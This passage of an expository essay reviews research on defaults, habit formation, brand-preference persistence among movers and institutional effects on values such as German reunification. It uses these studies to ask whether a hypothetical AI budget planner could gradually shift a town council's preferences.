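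*Defaults at Work* (2025), which gives those figures, describes a similar experiment with 149 employees in Belgium. A researcher raised the desks every evening, at first without telling anyone why, and three employees filed formal complaints of workplace bullying. Standing rose from 1.82 to 4.93 percent, but a week after the desks went back down, these departments did not differ significantly from those where the desks had been left alone. When the researcher explained the scheme and put up signs, standing reached 11.25 percent, then fell to 5.51 percent a week after the end. When health coaching was added, standing reached 18.80 percent, then fell to 10.66 percent. Coaching without the raised desks had no significant effect.

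Some of these employees may have formed a habit, while others may have learned that standing suited them or felt less conspicuous once colleagues were standing too. The default may also have partly persisted, because a desk that one person leaves raised is still raised for the next. The Belgian cameras counted standing workers without identifying them, so they cannot show whether the same people kept standing at work or whether they liked it.

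### The morning after a default

Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues followed individuals instead. In two experiments, they asked people to choose between a 7-minute questionnaire and a 12-minute one for the same pay, and preselected the longer one for half of them. In a third, people made ten choices to fill an online grocery basket, and half of them saw a healthier product preselected and enlarged each time. The next day, everyone chose again with nothing preselected.

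| Percentage choosing the option | Day 1, default group | Day 1, control group | Day 2, default group | Day 2, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer questionnaire, first experiment | 57.2 | 50.9 | 51.4 | 45.6 |
| Longer questionnaire, second experiment | 64.3 | 55.5 | 62.5 | 53.2 |
| Healthier product | 29.4 | 22.7 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

For the questionnaires, almost all of the effect lasted overnight, although on the second day of the first experiment it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). For food, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. The food choices were hypothetical, whereas people who picked the longer questionnaire had to fill it in.

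The last two experiments also measured attitudes, which were practically identical across the randomly assigned groups. People who chose the longer questionnaire did like it more and tended to choose it again, and Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues suggest that a change in attitude partly explains the carry-over. But people who had always liked long questionnaires would produce the same pattern, a problem that Chen and Risen found in the free-choice experiment. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem.

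That null result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the default in the second experiment changed the choices of only about nine people in a hundred. If each of them had come to like long questionnaires half a point more on the seven-point scale, the group's average would have risen by about 0.04, far too little to detect. The experiment shows that behaviour carried over, but it leaves open whether people also came to like long questionnaires more. They may just have repeated the previous day's answer.

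Carry-over seems harder to find when the second choice differs from the first. Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments of this kind. Where the default had affected the first choice, they found either no carry-over or an effect in the opposite direction. In one of these experiments, *Nudge for Good?* (Ghesla, Grieder and Schmitz, 2019), people who had given because of a default were no less generous afterwards.

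Accepting a default may change people's later choices less than choosing freely does. In *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults* (Donkers, Dellaert and colleagues, 2020), 1,589 people planned an imaginary trip to Toronto. A four-star hotel cost only $5 a night more than a three-star one, so more than nine in ten took it whether or not it was preselected. When the four-star hotel was not preselected, 45.1 percent went on to choose a luxury rental car, compared with 33.3 percent when it was preselected and 31.6 percent among people who chose the car first. Picking the better hotel themselves seems to have led people to conclude that they liked quality, whereas accepting it as a default did not. The choices were minutes apart, but the result supports the idea that a council that lets the default plan pass will change less than one that votes for it.

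### Which result would show a change of preference?

*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports the experiment that comes closest to answering this question. A telephone company in Afghanistan randomly assigned 949 employees to one of two defaults. About half had 5 percent of their salary put into a savings account unless they opted out, and the rest contributed nothing unless they opted in. Some employees also received matching contributions from the company. After two months, the first group was 40 percentage points more likely to be saving.

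After six months the company ended the matching payments and required every employee to decide again whether to continue. Half of those whose saving had started by default chose to continue, compared with 40 percent of the others. The default group still had larger balances well over a year later. Inertia cannot explain the difference in answers, because everyone faced the same choice and had to answer.

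A nudge can change later behaviour by teaching people something, without changing what they want. Employees who had saved by default were 7 percentage points more likely than those who had not to say that they were not too short of money to save. They were also 9 points more likely to say that the account had changed their desire to save. That answer could reflect a new preference, but 95 percent of the other group already called saving important, and the default barely changed that figure. Blumenstock and colleagues caution that employees may have found out how much they could comfortably put aside. In that case, they had wanted savings all along, and the default changed only their view of what they could afford.

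To show that preferences had changed, researchers would also have to rule that out. They could offer every employee an unexpected bonus, either as cash now or as a somewhat larger deposit for later, so that nobody had to wonder whether they could spare the money from their wages. If the people who had once saved by default still chose the deposit more often, the default had probably changed how much they wanted to save.

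None of the results above meets that standard, because inertia, learning or reliance could account for each of them. The shorter studies could also have missed a slow change in preferences, since the Afghan default lasted six months and the questionnaire default lasted one day. The Swedish records cover sixteen years but show only which funds savers held and when they switched.

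## How long do tastes formed by repeated choices last?

When Americans move to another state, they keep their tastes but leave behind the shops, prices and advertisements that surrounded their old choices. Their purchases after the move therefore give some idea of how long tastes last, over far more years than any experiment with defaults has covered. These records are easy to misread, though, because repetition can make people like something more, like it less, or want more of it regardless of how much they like it.

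### Exposure, habituation and habit

Encountering something repeatedly tends to make people like it more, even when they get nothing out of it. Robert Zajonc named this the mere exposure effect in 1968, and psychologists have found it with drawings, photographs, music and nonsense words. Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis put the average correlation between exposure and liking at 0.26, so exposure accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in liking. However, The Psychologist magazine reported that one team found no such effect with faces, possibly because volunteers were reluctant to say that they liked or disliked a person on looks alone.

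Habituation has the opposite effect, as people respond less to something the more often they encounter it. The same person can experience both effects in turn. Across 268 curves of liking against exposure, taken from 81 articles, liking tended to rise over the first repetitions and fall after many, at least for things people saw rather than heard.

Neither effect explains why the imaginary council would drift towards the roads plan. The planner shows all three plans every autumn, so exposure should make councillors like all three a little more, and habituation should make them tire of all three. Exposure could still count against options the planner never lists, such as a meeting hall in the empty mill, because those would stay unfamiliar.

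Habit formation makes people want more of what they have already chosen and used, so it could favour whichever plan the council keeps picking.

### Wanting more and enjoying it less

A habit can grow stronger while the pleasure it gives fades. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy note that studies of harmful addictions usually find both reinforcement and tolerance. Reinforcement means that consuming more now leads people to consume more later, and tolerance means that the same amount satisfies them less than it used to.

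A person can enjoy something less and still want it more, because wanting depends on how having it compares with going without. Suppose a man listens to an AI-chosen playlist every evening. At first, he values an evening with the playlist at 10 and an evening without it at 8. A year later, those values have fallen to 7 and 3. He enjoys the playlist less than before, but he would give up more to keep it because the difference has grown from 2 to 4. A survey would show that his enjoyment had declined, while a record of his listening might show an increase. Researchers have looked for this pattern in users of AI companions.

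Becker and Murphy use "addiction" for any good whose consumption today raises consumption tomorrow, including music, television, religion and jogging. They expect tolerance, where the same amount becomes less satisfying with past use, only in harmful addictions. A regular jogger, by contrast, may enjoy the same run more than a beginner does.

People might also keep choosing something without wanting it more. In *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (2002), Bernheim and Rangel propose that mechanisms such as attention affect behaviour independently of preferences. If the man presses play because the icon catches his eye, an observer can learn little about what he wants from his rising use.

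### A stock that builds up and decays

Becker and Murphy turn the idea of habit into a model with two equations:

satisfaction at time t = u[y(t), c(t), S(t)]

dS/dt = c(t) − δS(t)

Here c is how much of the habit-forming good the person consumes, and y is how much they consume of everything else. S is a stock of past consumption, which Becker and Murphy call consumption capital. Each unit consumed adds to the stock, and a fraction δ of the stock disappears per unit of time as the effects of past consumption wear off. The function u converts all three quantities into satisfaction. (The full model also lets people spend money to run the stock down faster.)

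For a habit to form, a larger stock must make one more unit of the good more valuable. That isn't quite enough, because the people in the model look ahead. A smoker who sees that more smoking today will do more damage later has a reason to hold back. Consumption rises with the stock only if

(σ + 2δ) × α_cS > −α_SS

where σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, α_cS measures how much the stock raises the value of another unit, and α_SS, which is negative, measures how quickly the effects of adding to the stock get worse as it grows. The more heavily someone discounts the future, the easier it is to meet the condition. For someone who ignores the future completely, any positive α_cS will do. People choosing from an AI planner's lists probably give little thought to how the choices will affect their tastes, so this extreme case may describe them better than the farsighted one.

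A habit does not necessarily keep growing once it forms. Near a level of consumption that would sustain itself, the model's solution is a straight line, c = a + bS, where S is the stock of past consumption and b is the extra consumption caused by each unit of stock. If two people are identical except that one starts with a slightly larger stock, the gap between their stocks changes at the rate b − δ, where δ is the rate at which the stock fades. The gap shrinks if b is smaller than δ and grows if b is larger.

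When δ is 0.20 a year, a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.37 after twenty years if b is 0.15, but grows to 2.72 if b is 0.25.

Consumption can't grow like this forever. In Becker and Murphy's fuller version, the pull of the stock weakens as the stock gets larger, so people who start above a threshold settle at a high level of consumption, while people who start below it give up the good. They think this is why few people smoke only a little. A temporary push can carry someone over the threshold. Their example is American soldiers who took up drugs in Vietnam. Most stopped after coming home, but many did not, and others switched to alcohol.

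By the definition applied to the council, this is a change of preference, because someone with a large stock ranks options differently from before, keeps doing so after any frame has gone, and need not have learned anything. Becker and Murphy would not call it one, because they hold u fixed and let only S change, following an earlier argument by Becker and George Stigler that tastes are stable.

The model assumes that people look ahead. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* shows that the earlier evidence for this was fragile, then offers a better test using cigarette taxes that American states had passed but not yet brought in. Smoking fell before the taxes rose, so smokers seem to take some account of the future, although a tax rise is much easier to foresee than a change in one's own tastes.

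### Moving to a state with a different favourite

The model does not specify how fast the stock decays, and that rate determines whether a taste lasts for weeks or decades. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow estimated the rate from grocery purchases in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (2010).

A brand that dominates in one part of the United States can be minor in another. Bronnenberg and Dubé (2016) report in *The Formation of Consumer Brand Preferences* that a leading brand's highest and lowest market shares among American cities differ by 41 percentage points on average. A person who moves therefore often goes from a place where most people buy one brand to a place where a rival is more popular.

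The purchases came from a panel run by the research firm Nielsen, whose members scan the barcodes of the packaged goods they buy. Bronnenberg and colleagues surveyed the same households about where they were born, where they lived now and when they had moved. Their final sample contained 38,098 households, 10,412 of which had left their state of birth, and 238 product categories, from bagels to antacids. In each category they took the two best-selling brands and calculated what share of a household's purchases went to the leading one. Then they placed each mover on a scale between the two states:

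relative share = (mover's share − birth state's share) ÷ (new state's share − birth state's share)

The two states' shares are averages for people who never moved, so a relative share of 0 means the mover still shops like people in the old state, and 1 means the mover shops like lifelong residents of the new one. Movers would average 1 from the start if people simply bought whatever local shops promoted, and would stay at 0 if their tastes were fixed in childhood.

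Recent movers averaged about 0.6. They faced the same shelves, prices and advertising as their new neighbours, so Bronnenberg and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.4 to the movers' past. That gap took more than twenty years to halve, and movers still differed detectably from lifelong residents after fifty.

If someone moves from a state where a brand has 70 percent of purchases to one where it has 40 percent, about 60 percent of the 30-point gap closes at once, so at first the mover buys the brand 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 40 = 52 percent of the time. The later figures in the table follow the curve that Bronnenberg and colleagues fitted to all the movers.

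| | Gap closed | Share of purchases going to the brand |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 0% | 70% |
| Just after it | about 60% | 52% |
| Twenty years later | about 78% | about 46% |
| Fifty years later | about 89% | about 43% |
| Lifelong resident | – | 40% |

To estimate the rate of decay, they used a simplified version of Becker and Murphy's model in which shoppers don't look ahead:

y = αμ + (1 − α)k

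In the model, a shopper's probability of buying the leading brand rather than its rival depends on current conditions, such as price, shelf space and advertising, and on the brand's average share of the shopper's past purchases, with recent years counting for more. Current conditions have an estimated weight of 0.62, and past purchases have the remaining 0.38. The influence of each year's purchases decays by 2.6 percent a year, which gives it a half-life of 26.5 years.

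These figures come from a working paper, and the published article barely differs. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012) again attribute 40 percent of the geographic variation in market shares to lasting brand preferences. Bronnenberg and Dubé's later review summarises the published results as an immediate drop of nearly 60 percent, after which the rest decays by 2.5 percent a year and takes more than twenty years to halve. Changing an assumption about childhood makes a larger difference. When the web appendix to *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* assumes that children start life with part of their parents' brand history, the half-life falls to between 16 and 19 years.

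### Were the movers different to begin with?

People who leave Ohio for California may never have had typical Ohio tastes. If their tastes already lay between those of the two states, their relative share would be between 0 and 1 even if habit had no effect.

Bronnenberg and colleagues checked this in two ways. During the two years of scanning, 226 people in the sample moved, which let the researchers compare their purchases before and after. Among those who moved in the second year, the relative share before the move was 0.09, not reliably different from 0. It then rose as they moved, about as fast as it would if each person's share jumped to 0.62 on arrival.

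The other check used brands launched after 1954. Someone who left Ohio before a brand existed can't have formed a habit of buying it there, so they should shop for it like a Californian. These people had an average relative share of 0.85, with a margin of error of about 0.2 in either direction. That is compatible with 1, but also with a modest difference in temperament.

The method also relies on today's brand shares in the movers' old states being a fair guide to those of fifty years ago, when many of the movers were growing up. Newspaper surveys from 1948 to 1968, which cover 27 of the categories, show that individual shares had since changed a lot, but not in a consistent direction.

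### What exactly persisted?

Moving to a new state is close to a natural version of the test in which someone removes the planner's frame and watches how the council votes. It is harsher in one respect, because the new state's shelves and advertisements favour the other brand. On this reading, the 60 percent that vanishes on arrival resembles repeated bias, and the remaining 40 percent may reflect changed preferences.

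It is only a candidate, because moving doesn't hold people's beliefs about quality fixed. Bronnenberg and colleagues say they use "brand preferences" as shorthand for willingness to pay, which includes anything people have learned about quality. A mover who sticks with the old coffee may think it is better coffee. Even if that belief is mistaken, it could last through twenty years of weekly shopping, because shoppers who are content with one brand may never try the other. In their review, Bronnenberg and Dubé find mixed evidence on how fast people learn about products by using them.

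At a 2010 conference, Weinberg asked in his *Discussion of "The Evolution of Brand Preferences"* whether brand preferences persist because of habit, or because of past advertising or other people's example. The data only partly separate these explanations. Past experience had a weight of 51 percent in the most heavily advertised categories and 35 percent in the rest. It also had more weight for products that people use around others with the label showing, such as beer and ketchup (46 percent), than for products like toothpaste (33 percent). Advertising and other people's example therefore probably contribute, though neither comparison proves it. Bronnenberg and colleagues think habit also plays some part, because plenty of persistence remained where both of these influences were low.

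Movers may also be slow to adopt local tastes simply because they are getting older, and older people compare fewer products when they shop.

Scanner records also don't show whether people enjoy what they buy. In blind taste tests, people often can't pick out the brand they say they prefer, which suggests that flavour isn't why they keep buying it. But the brand name itself may add to the experience. Bronnenberg and Dubé describe a clinical trial in which an antihistamine worked better on people who had seen advertisements for it than on people who had seen advertisements for a competitor.

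Brand preferences are also minor tastes. People can switch ketchups without reconsidering what matters to them, and few would defend their choice to a neighbour. A preference for libraries over roads is connected to a person's other values and to what their friends think, so it could be harder to change, or harder to change back.

Adults' brand preferences do change eventually. People who moved at 25 or later made about the same initial jump toward local preferences as everyone else and then continued to converge, which contradicts the old marketing claim that parents fix their children's brand preferences for life. Surveys that followed individuals also found that preferences change. The psychologist Lester Guest asked 813 schoolchildren about their favourite brands in 1941 and reached a fifth of them again as adults. They named the same brand 39 percent of the time after twelve years and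 26 percent after twenty. Some of those matches would occur by chance, because a popular brand is a likely answer at any age.

### Short pushes and early ones

On these estimates, a brief influence on people's choices has almost no lasting effect, even with a half-life of 26 years. Bronnenberg and colleagues consider two brands that each have half the market. If one cuts its price by about 15 percent, its share rises at once to 56 percent. If the cut is permanent, the share rises gradually to 60 percent over the following decades, but if the old price returns after a year, the share drops back to 50.1 percent, because a single year adds little to a stock that took decades to build. This may also explain why most research on advertising finds effects that die out within six months.

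Young people are an exception, because their stock is small. In the model, the latest year makes up about 4 percent of the stock for someone with forty earlier years of purchases, and about a third for someone with two.

American beer drinkers fit this pattern. *Millennials and the Take-Off of Craft Brands* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and Joo, 2021) found that people born after 1980 spent 34 percent of their beer money on craft brands in 2018, compared with 20 percent among Baby Boomers. It attributed 85 percent of this gap to what people had been able to buy earlier in life, whereas commentators had attributed the gap to generational values. The estimate draws on differences in when craft breweries reached each place, partly because states legalised pub breweries in different years. People of the same generation therefore reached the drinking age of 21 with different beers on sale.

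In Russia, an anti-alcohol campaign in the late 1980s sharply changed the relative supply of spirits and lighter drinks. In *The Long-Run Effects of a Public Policy on Alcohol Tastes and Mortality*, Kueng and Yakovlev (2014) found that men who were young at the time still leaned towards lighter drinks decades later, and that the growth of the beer market in the late 1990s had a similar effect. The published version (Kueng and Yakovlev, 2021) connects the shift to less binge drinking and fewer deaths. In its simulations, lasting tastes reduce male mortality by another 23 percent over twenty years. The comparison is less clean than one between movers, because men of different ages also lived through the Soviet collapse at different points in their lives. Still, the study suggests that a few years of altered supply can affect tastes for decades if they come when people are starting to choose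 for themselves.

In both cases, the supply of drinks changed. An AI planner that keeps every option available and only changes their order would influence people less strongly, but it could do so for much longer.

### When popularity decides the order

The influences described so far come from outside, but people's past purchases can also affect what they see next. Shops often give each brand shelf space in proportion to its sales, and online systems that rank options by past popularity work the same way.

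Bronnenberg and colleagues simulated such a market for a hundred years, with one brand starting at 75 percent of sales and random shocks every year. When tastes faded at the slow rate they had estimated, the brand's share ended within ten percentage points of where it started in 72 percent of the runs. When tastes faded almost completely from one year to the next, this happened in 22 percent of the runs, about what one would expect if the final shares were random. Slow-fading tastes kept the market stable because one bad year could not erase the tastes people had formed over the previous thirty.

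They also calculated how long a latecomer would need to catch up. If one brand has the market to itself for 5 years, an equally good rival with 60 percent of the shelf space needs 12 years to catch up. If the head start is 15 years, the rival needs 23.

Real brands have kept their lead less often than the simulation might suggest. A much-quoted survey in the trade press found that 20 of the 25 leading American brands of 1923 still led in 1983. But those were mostly foods, and when Peter Golder extended the comparison to 100 categories, only 23 percent of the 1923 leaders still led in 1997.

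### A rough estimate for the council

Nobody has measured how long a taste for one kind of budget lasts. If it behaved like a taste in groceries, the same equation would give a rough estimate. Suppose a councillor would choose the roads plan over the library plan 50 percent of the time without a label, but 70 percent of the time when the roads plan is labelled "recommended". Suppose also that all of the councillor's experience with budgets comes from thirty years with that label. When the town removes it, the probability of choosing the roads plan would fall to 0.62 × 50 + 0.38 × 70, or about 58 percent. Twenty years later, it would still be about 55 percent.

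Most of the label's effect would therefore disappear as soon as the label was gone, but a smaller part could outlast the councillor's career. As with coffee, that part might as easily be beliefs about roads as a liking for them. Councillors elected after the label was gone would have none of this lasting effect unless others in the town passed the taste on to them.

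## Do institutions change what people value over decades?

Parents, schools and colleagues pass values on to people who never had the experience that produced them, so values can outlast a taste for a brand of ketchup, which mostly ends with the person who has it. If institutions that last for decades, such as markets or welfare states, change what people value, an AI planner that frames a town's choices for thirty years might too. Economists traditionally assumed that preferences are fixed, which rules out both effects.

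### The case for fixed tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977) gave the best-known defence of that assumption in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everyone and will still be there next year. They admit that nobody can prove this directly, and their argument is about method. An economist who assumes stable tastes has to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes to explain behaviour, instead of stopping at a change of taste.

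Some of those prices never appear in a shop. In their theory, people combine goods, time and skill to produce the things they ultimately want, such as the enjoyment of music:

M = M(t, S)

M is the enjoyment a person gets, t is the time she spends listening, and S is her skill at appreciating music, which grows with past listening. If an hour of Mozart gives her two units of enjoyment as a beginner and four after years of concerts, each unit now takes fifteen minutes instead of thirty, so she chooses more of it. Stigler and Becker would say that she has become better at listening and her tastes are the same, while a friend would say that she has developed a taste for Mozart.

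Tolerance to heroin is the reverse case in the theory. Past use makes euphoria harder to produce, so someone who will do almost anything to get it takes more of the drug.

They treat advertising as a change in price too:

price of the benefit = price of the product ÷ g(A)

Here g(A) is the benefit that buyers believe one unit of the product gives them when the firm advertises at level A. If a buyer thinks a £60 necklace provides two units of prestige, each unit costs her £30. If an advertisement persuades her that it provides three, each costs £20, and she may buy more jewellery without caring more about prestige. The theory applies whether or not her belief is true.

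On this account, thirty years of roads plans would make the imaginary councillors quick at judging road schemes and slow at judging libraries. Deciding well about roads would take them less effort, but their ranking of ends would stay the same. This explanation is a serious rival to preference change, and it predicts that the councillors should vote for the library plan again if an official did the hard work of assessing it for them. If they didn't, Stigler and Becker could still propose some other hidden skill or price, but a "roads skill" that no help could offset would be hard to tell apart from a new preference.

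### Five ways institutions could shape values

In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) draws on anthropology, psychology and experimental economics to argue that preferences are not fixed. He defines preferences broadly, as whatever accounts for a person's actions besides beliefs and abilities, including moral commitments and habits. But he says an institution has changed preferences only if the effect also shows up in situations outside that institution. He describes five ways institutions might change preferences.

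Markets frame choices differently from families or governments. In experiments by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, one participant proposed how to divide $10 with another. Proposers offered significantly less when they had earned the role by doing well in a quiz and the experimenters described the division as an "exchange". In Rwanda, people had to share inherited land with relatives who had too little, but not land they had bought. Bowles thinks market settings bring out selfish behaviour that people were already capable of, since the same pool of participants acted more generously in other settings. He suggests that people might keep making the same choice after the frame is gone, but he knew of no evidence that they do. The later experiments with defaults found some carry-over of this kind, though none showed that preferences had changed.

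**Rewards.** Paying people to do something can make them like it less. William Upton studied 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver, some of whom were offered money. Among people who had given blood often, those offered money were substantially less likely to donate than those who weren't. Among people with little motivation, the offer may have increased donations slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bowles warns against blaming markets in particular, because close supervision and deadlines seem to have similar effects.

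Institutions can change norms by influencing who deals with whom and how often, and so which kinds of behaviour are rewarded. Thai wholesale buyers bought rice from strangers because they could easily check its quality, but they bought raw rubber from sellers they trusted because they couldn't judge it at the point of sale. In Peter Kollock's laboratory experiments, trust between traders likewise grew only when contracts could not guarantee quality. Bowles argues that markets with near-perfect contracts give people less reason to become trustworthy.

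People seem to carry lessons from their work into the rest of their lives. Melvin Kohn and his collaborators surveyed male employees in the United States, Japan and Poland, and found that men who directed their own work also valued self-direction more in their children. Data that followed people over time suggested that the jobs influenced the men, though independent-minded men may also choose independent jobs. Robert Karasek found a similar pattern in Swedish data from 1968 to 1974, when many employers were redesigning jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics, and the pattern was significant in eight of nine subgroups.

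An experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer comes closer to testing whether an institution's effects outlast it. Groups of five decided how much to contribute to a common fund. For eight rounds, some groups played under rules that made generosity serve self-interest, while others faced a real conflict between fairness and self-interest. Then all the groups played seven rounds with the conflict. Among groups that had been allowed to talk, those that had started without the conflict gave significantly less than the others and said that fairness mattered less to their decisions. The earlier rules had apparently left them out of practice at thinking about fairness. The effect outlasted those rules, but the experiment followed it for only seven rounds.

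**Transmission.** Institutions also influence how people learn values from each other, for example by sending children to schools instead of leaving their education to relatives. Bowles includes conformity here, because people often copy whatever is common. In his model, two rival values x and y are in balance when

ασ(p − k) ÷ (1 − α) = b_y − b_x

where p is the share of people who hold x, and b_x and b_y are the average payoffs to people who hold each value. Conformity favours x when p is above k and y when it is below. σ is the strength of that pull, and α is the weight that conformity has relative to payoffs. If α is 0.5, σ is 1 and k is 0.5, a value held by 70 percent of people can survive even if it leaves them 0.2 worse off than its rival. At 90 percent, it can survive a disadvantage of 0.4. So a value can remain common partly because it is already common.

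Bowles found most of the five effects plausible, but wrote that few had evidence that "will convince a confirmed skeptic". He also noted that nobody knew how long such traits last once people leave the environment that produced them.

### Germany after reunification

East Germans had lived under a communist state for over forty years when West Germany's political and economic system replaced it in 1990. If the old system had changed their values, they should still have differed from West Germans after reunification.

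Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, tested this with a household survey that asked the same questions in 1997 and 2002. Interviewers asked who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. The answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces". The sample contained about 11,400 sets of answers from West Germans and 7,000 from East Germans, including those who had since moved to the other side.

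After accounting for age, education, occupation, household income and several other characteristics, East Germans in 1997 were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans to give the state all or most of the responsibility, depending on the question. The gap was much wider among older people, who had spent more of their lives under communism. It was 21 to 49 points for people born in 1930 or earlier and 3 to 11 points for those born after 1975.

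By 2002 the gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would disappear twenty to forty years after reunification if it kept shrinking at a steady rate. Looking only at people who answered in both years, they found that about two thirds of the narrowing came from individuals changing their minds. The rest came from younger people replacing older ones.

East Germans may also have supported state provision because they benefited from it. The East was poorer and received large transfers from the rest of the country. Adjusting for these transfers reduced the gap in support between East and West Germans by about a quarter.

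Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attribute that remainder to communism's effect on preferences, but some of it may be a difference in beliefs. East Germans were more likely to think that social conditions determine how a person's life turns out. An East German who believes that poverty is rarely the fault of the poor has a reason to want state support, even if she values the same things as a West German who thinks it often is.

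The convergence later slowed. When interviewers repeated the questions in 2017, East Germans were still more in favour of state provision, and most of the narrowing since 2002 had come from younger generations replacing older ones. At that pace, the gap in views on state support for the sick would take about another century to close. Even among people born in the 1990s, those with an East German parent were more likely to favour state support for families. These attitudes seem to have partly stopped changing and partly passed to the next generation, whereas the movers' grocery habits kept shifting towards local ones for decades.

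### A border older than the regime

The comparison assumes that East and West Germans would have had the same attitudes if the country had never been divided. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that the two populations already differed before the Second World War. The dividing line, which the Allies agreed on in 1944, followed the borders of older states and provinces.

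| Average across counties, 1924–25 | Later West Germany | Later East Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar share of the labour force | 35.6% | 47.4% |
| Communist vote | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Vote for all left-wing parties | 25.4% | 40.6% |
| Protestant share of the population | 49% | 91% |

Migration probably widened the differences between East and West Germans. About a fifth of East Germany's population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. In surveys taken decades later, these migrants wanted a smaller role for the state than other West Germans did, so East Germany had probably lost many of the people who liked state provision least.

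Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln anticipated part of this objection. They argue that if the gap existed only because of who left, individual East Germans should have kept the same views after 1990, yet many changed them. This is good evidence that attitudes can change when institutions do, but it doesn't show how much of the 1997 gap communism caused. The age pattern doesn't show this either, because the region's old left-wing traditions could also have been strongest among its oldest residents.

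Becker and colleagues conclude that earlier differences and selective migration may explain some of the original result, but they don't dismiss it. The regime probably did change attitudes, but by less than the raw gap suggests, and nobody has established how much less.

### Soap operas and village councils

A television channel is a much milder influence than a communist state. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea studied Brazil's Globo network in *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012). Globo reached different parts of the country in different years, and its popular soap operas showed small families at a time when large ones were still common in Brazil. Among leading female characters aged fifty or under, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had only one.

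La Ferrara and her colleagues used census data from 1970 to 1991 to compare women in areas that already received Globo with women in areas that did not yet. Access to the channel reduced a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by about half a percentage point, or roughly 5 percent of the average rate. The effect was strongest among poorer women. Globo might have expanded first into places where birth rates were about to fall anyway, but its staggered arrival makes this easier to check than a simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers would.

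Nobody paid or ordered these women to have smaller families, so the result shows that a shared source of images can change a major life decision. But a change in births doesn't show whether the women's wishes changed. Some may have come to want fewer children, while others may have wanted fewer all along and learned from television that a small family was possible or respectable.

*Powerful Women* (2009), a study of Indian villages, separated these possibilities better. India reserves a third of village council leaderships for women, and West Bengal chose the villages at random. Lori Beaman and colleagues played villagers the same leader's speech, read by a man for some and by a woman for others. In villages that had never been required to have a woman leader, men judged the woman to be less effective, but this bias disappeared where a woman had held the post.

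Although the villagers' beliefs about women's ability had shifted, their stated preference for male leaders did not change. Even so, after ten years of quotas, women were more likely to run for unreserved seats and win them.

### Choosing a worldview

Institutions can shape people's values, but people might also adopt values partly because they expect to be happier with them. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, by Douglas Bernheim and co-authors, describes mathematically how this could work. In the theory, people adopt worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences. They judge the future partly by the worldview they hold now and partly by the one they expect to hold later. The balance depends on a trait called mindset flexibility.

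A simplified version shows what the trait does. If m is the weight that a person places on her future worldview, then

value of adopting a new worldview = (1 − m) × (value of the future by her present worldview) + m × (value of the future by the new one)

Suppose a councillor cares most about places to meet and expects years of budgets that favour roads. She values that future at 3 under her present worldview, but would value it at 8 if she came to see smooth roads as the mark of a good town. If she gives weight m to the new view's valuation and her vote makes no difference to the budgets, adopting the new view is worth 3(1 − m) + 8m, which is more than 3 for any m above zero.

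If her vote does matter, her conversion would shift even more money to roads. That future is worth only 1 by her present worldview, but 9 by the new one. Converting is therefore worth 1 + 8m, and she will do it only if m is above 0.25. A less flexible councillor will keep her values because she doesn't want to become someone who votes against them.

In this version of the theory, people adapt their values most easily to things they can't influence. Many East Germans may have adapted this way under a state they could not vote out, though the survey cannot show whether they did. The theory offers possible explanations for behaviour economists observe. Whether councillors would respond to an AI planner in this way depends on how flexible they are and whether they think their votes still matter.

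### How far does an AI planner resemble an institution?

Many people could be exposed to a single AI planner for decades, as they were to the institutions in these studies. If hundreds of towns used the same planner, the same column could be missing from every town's summary sheet. Conformity might then strengthen the effect, since councillors who looked to neighbouring towns would find them making similar choices. The effect would also be harder to detect. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln could compare East Germans with West Germans, but if every town used the planner, researchers would have no comparison group.

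The differences are at least as important. The East German state ran the schools, controlled the press and television, set wages and restricted what people could say. The planner in the example draws up three budgets a year, which the council can reject. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln list indoctrination, state control of schools and media, and getting used to an all-encompassing state as possible reasons for the gap, but a comparison of East with West cannot fully separate them. Only the last has much in common with using a planner. If schools and propaganda caused most of the gap, the German case is weak evidence about AI.

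Bowles gives another reason for doubt. He thinks people acquire values much as they acquire an accent, and he cites William Labov's research on speech in Philadelphia, which found that people pick up an accent from friends and rivals rather than from teachers or radio announcers. If so, a planner's summary sheet may have little direct effect on what councillors value. It would have more effect if it changed what they talked about with one another, for instance by giving them no reason to mention places to meet. The Brazilian result is some evidence against Bowles's view, because viewers' families changed after the viewers watched characters they would never meet.

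Of Bowles's five effects, the one involving tasks may fit the planner best. Councillors who once drafted budgets would now approve them, which would make their work more passive without forcing them to do anything. Judging by the Swedish workers, they might become less active in other parts of public life too. This would differ from learning to love roads, since they could lose interest in choosing the town's aims without acquiring a new one.

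Researchers could study this before everyone has a planner by introducing planners gradually, as happened with Globo. Towns could start using one in different years, in random order. Researchers would ask councillors and residents to rank the town's goals before the planner arrived, and again several years later without showing them any plans. They would also need to check whether beliefs had changed, as Beaman and her colleagues did in India.

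## What have experiments on repeated AI use found?

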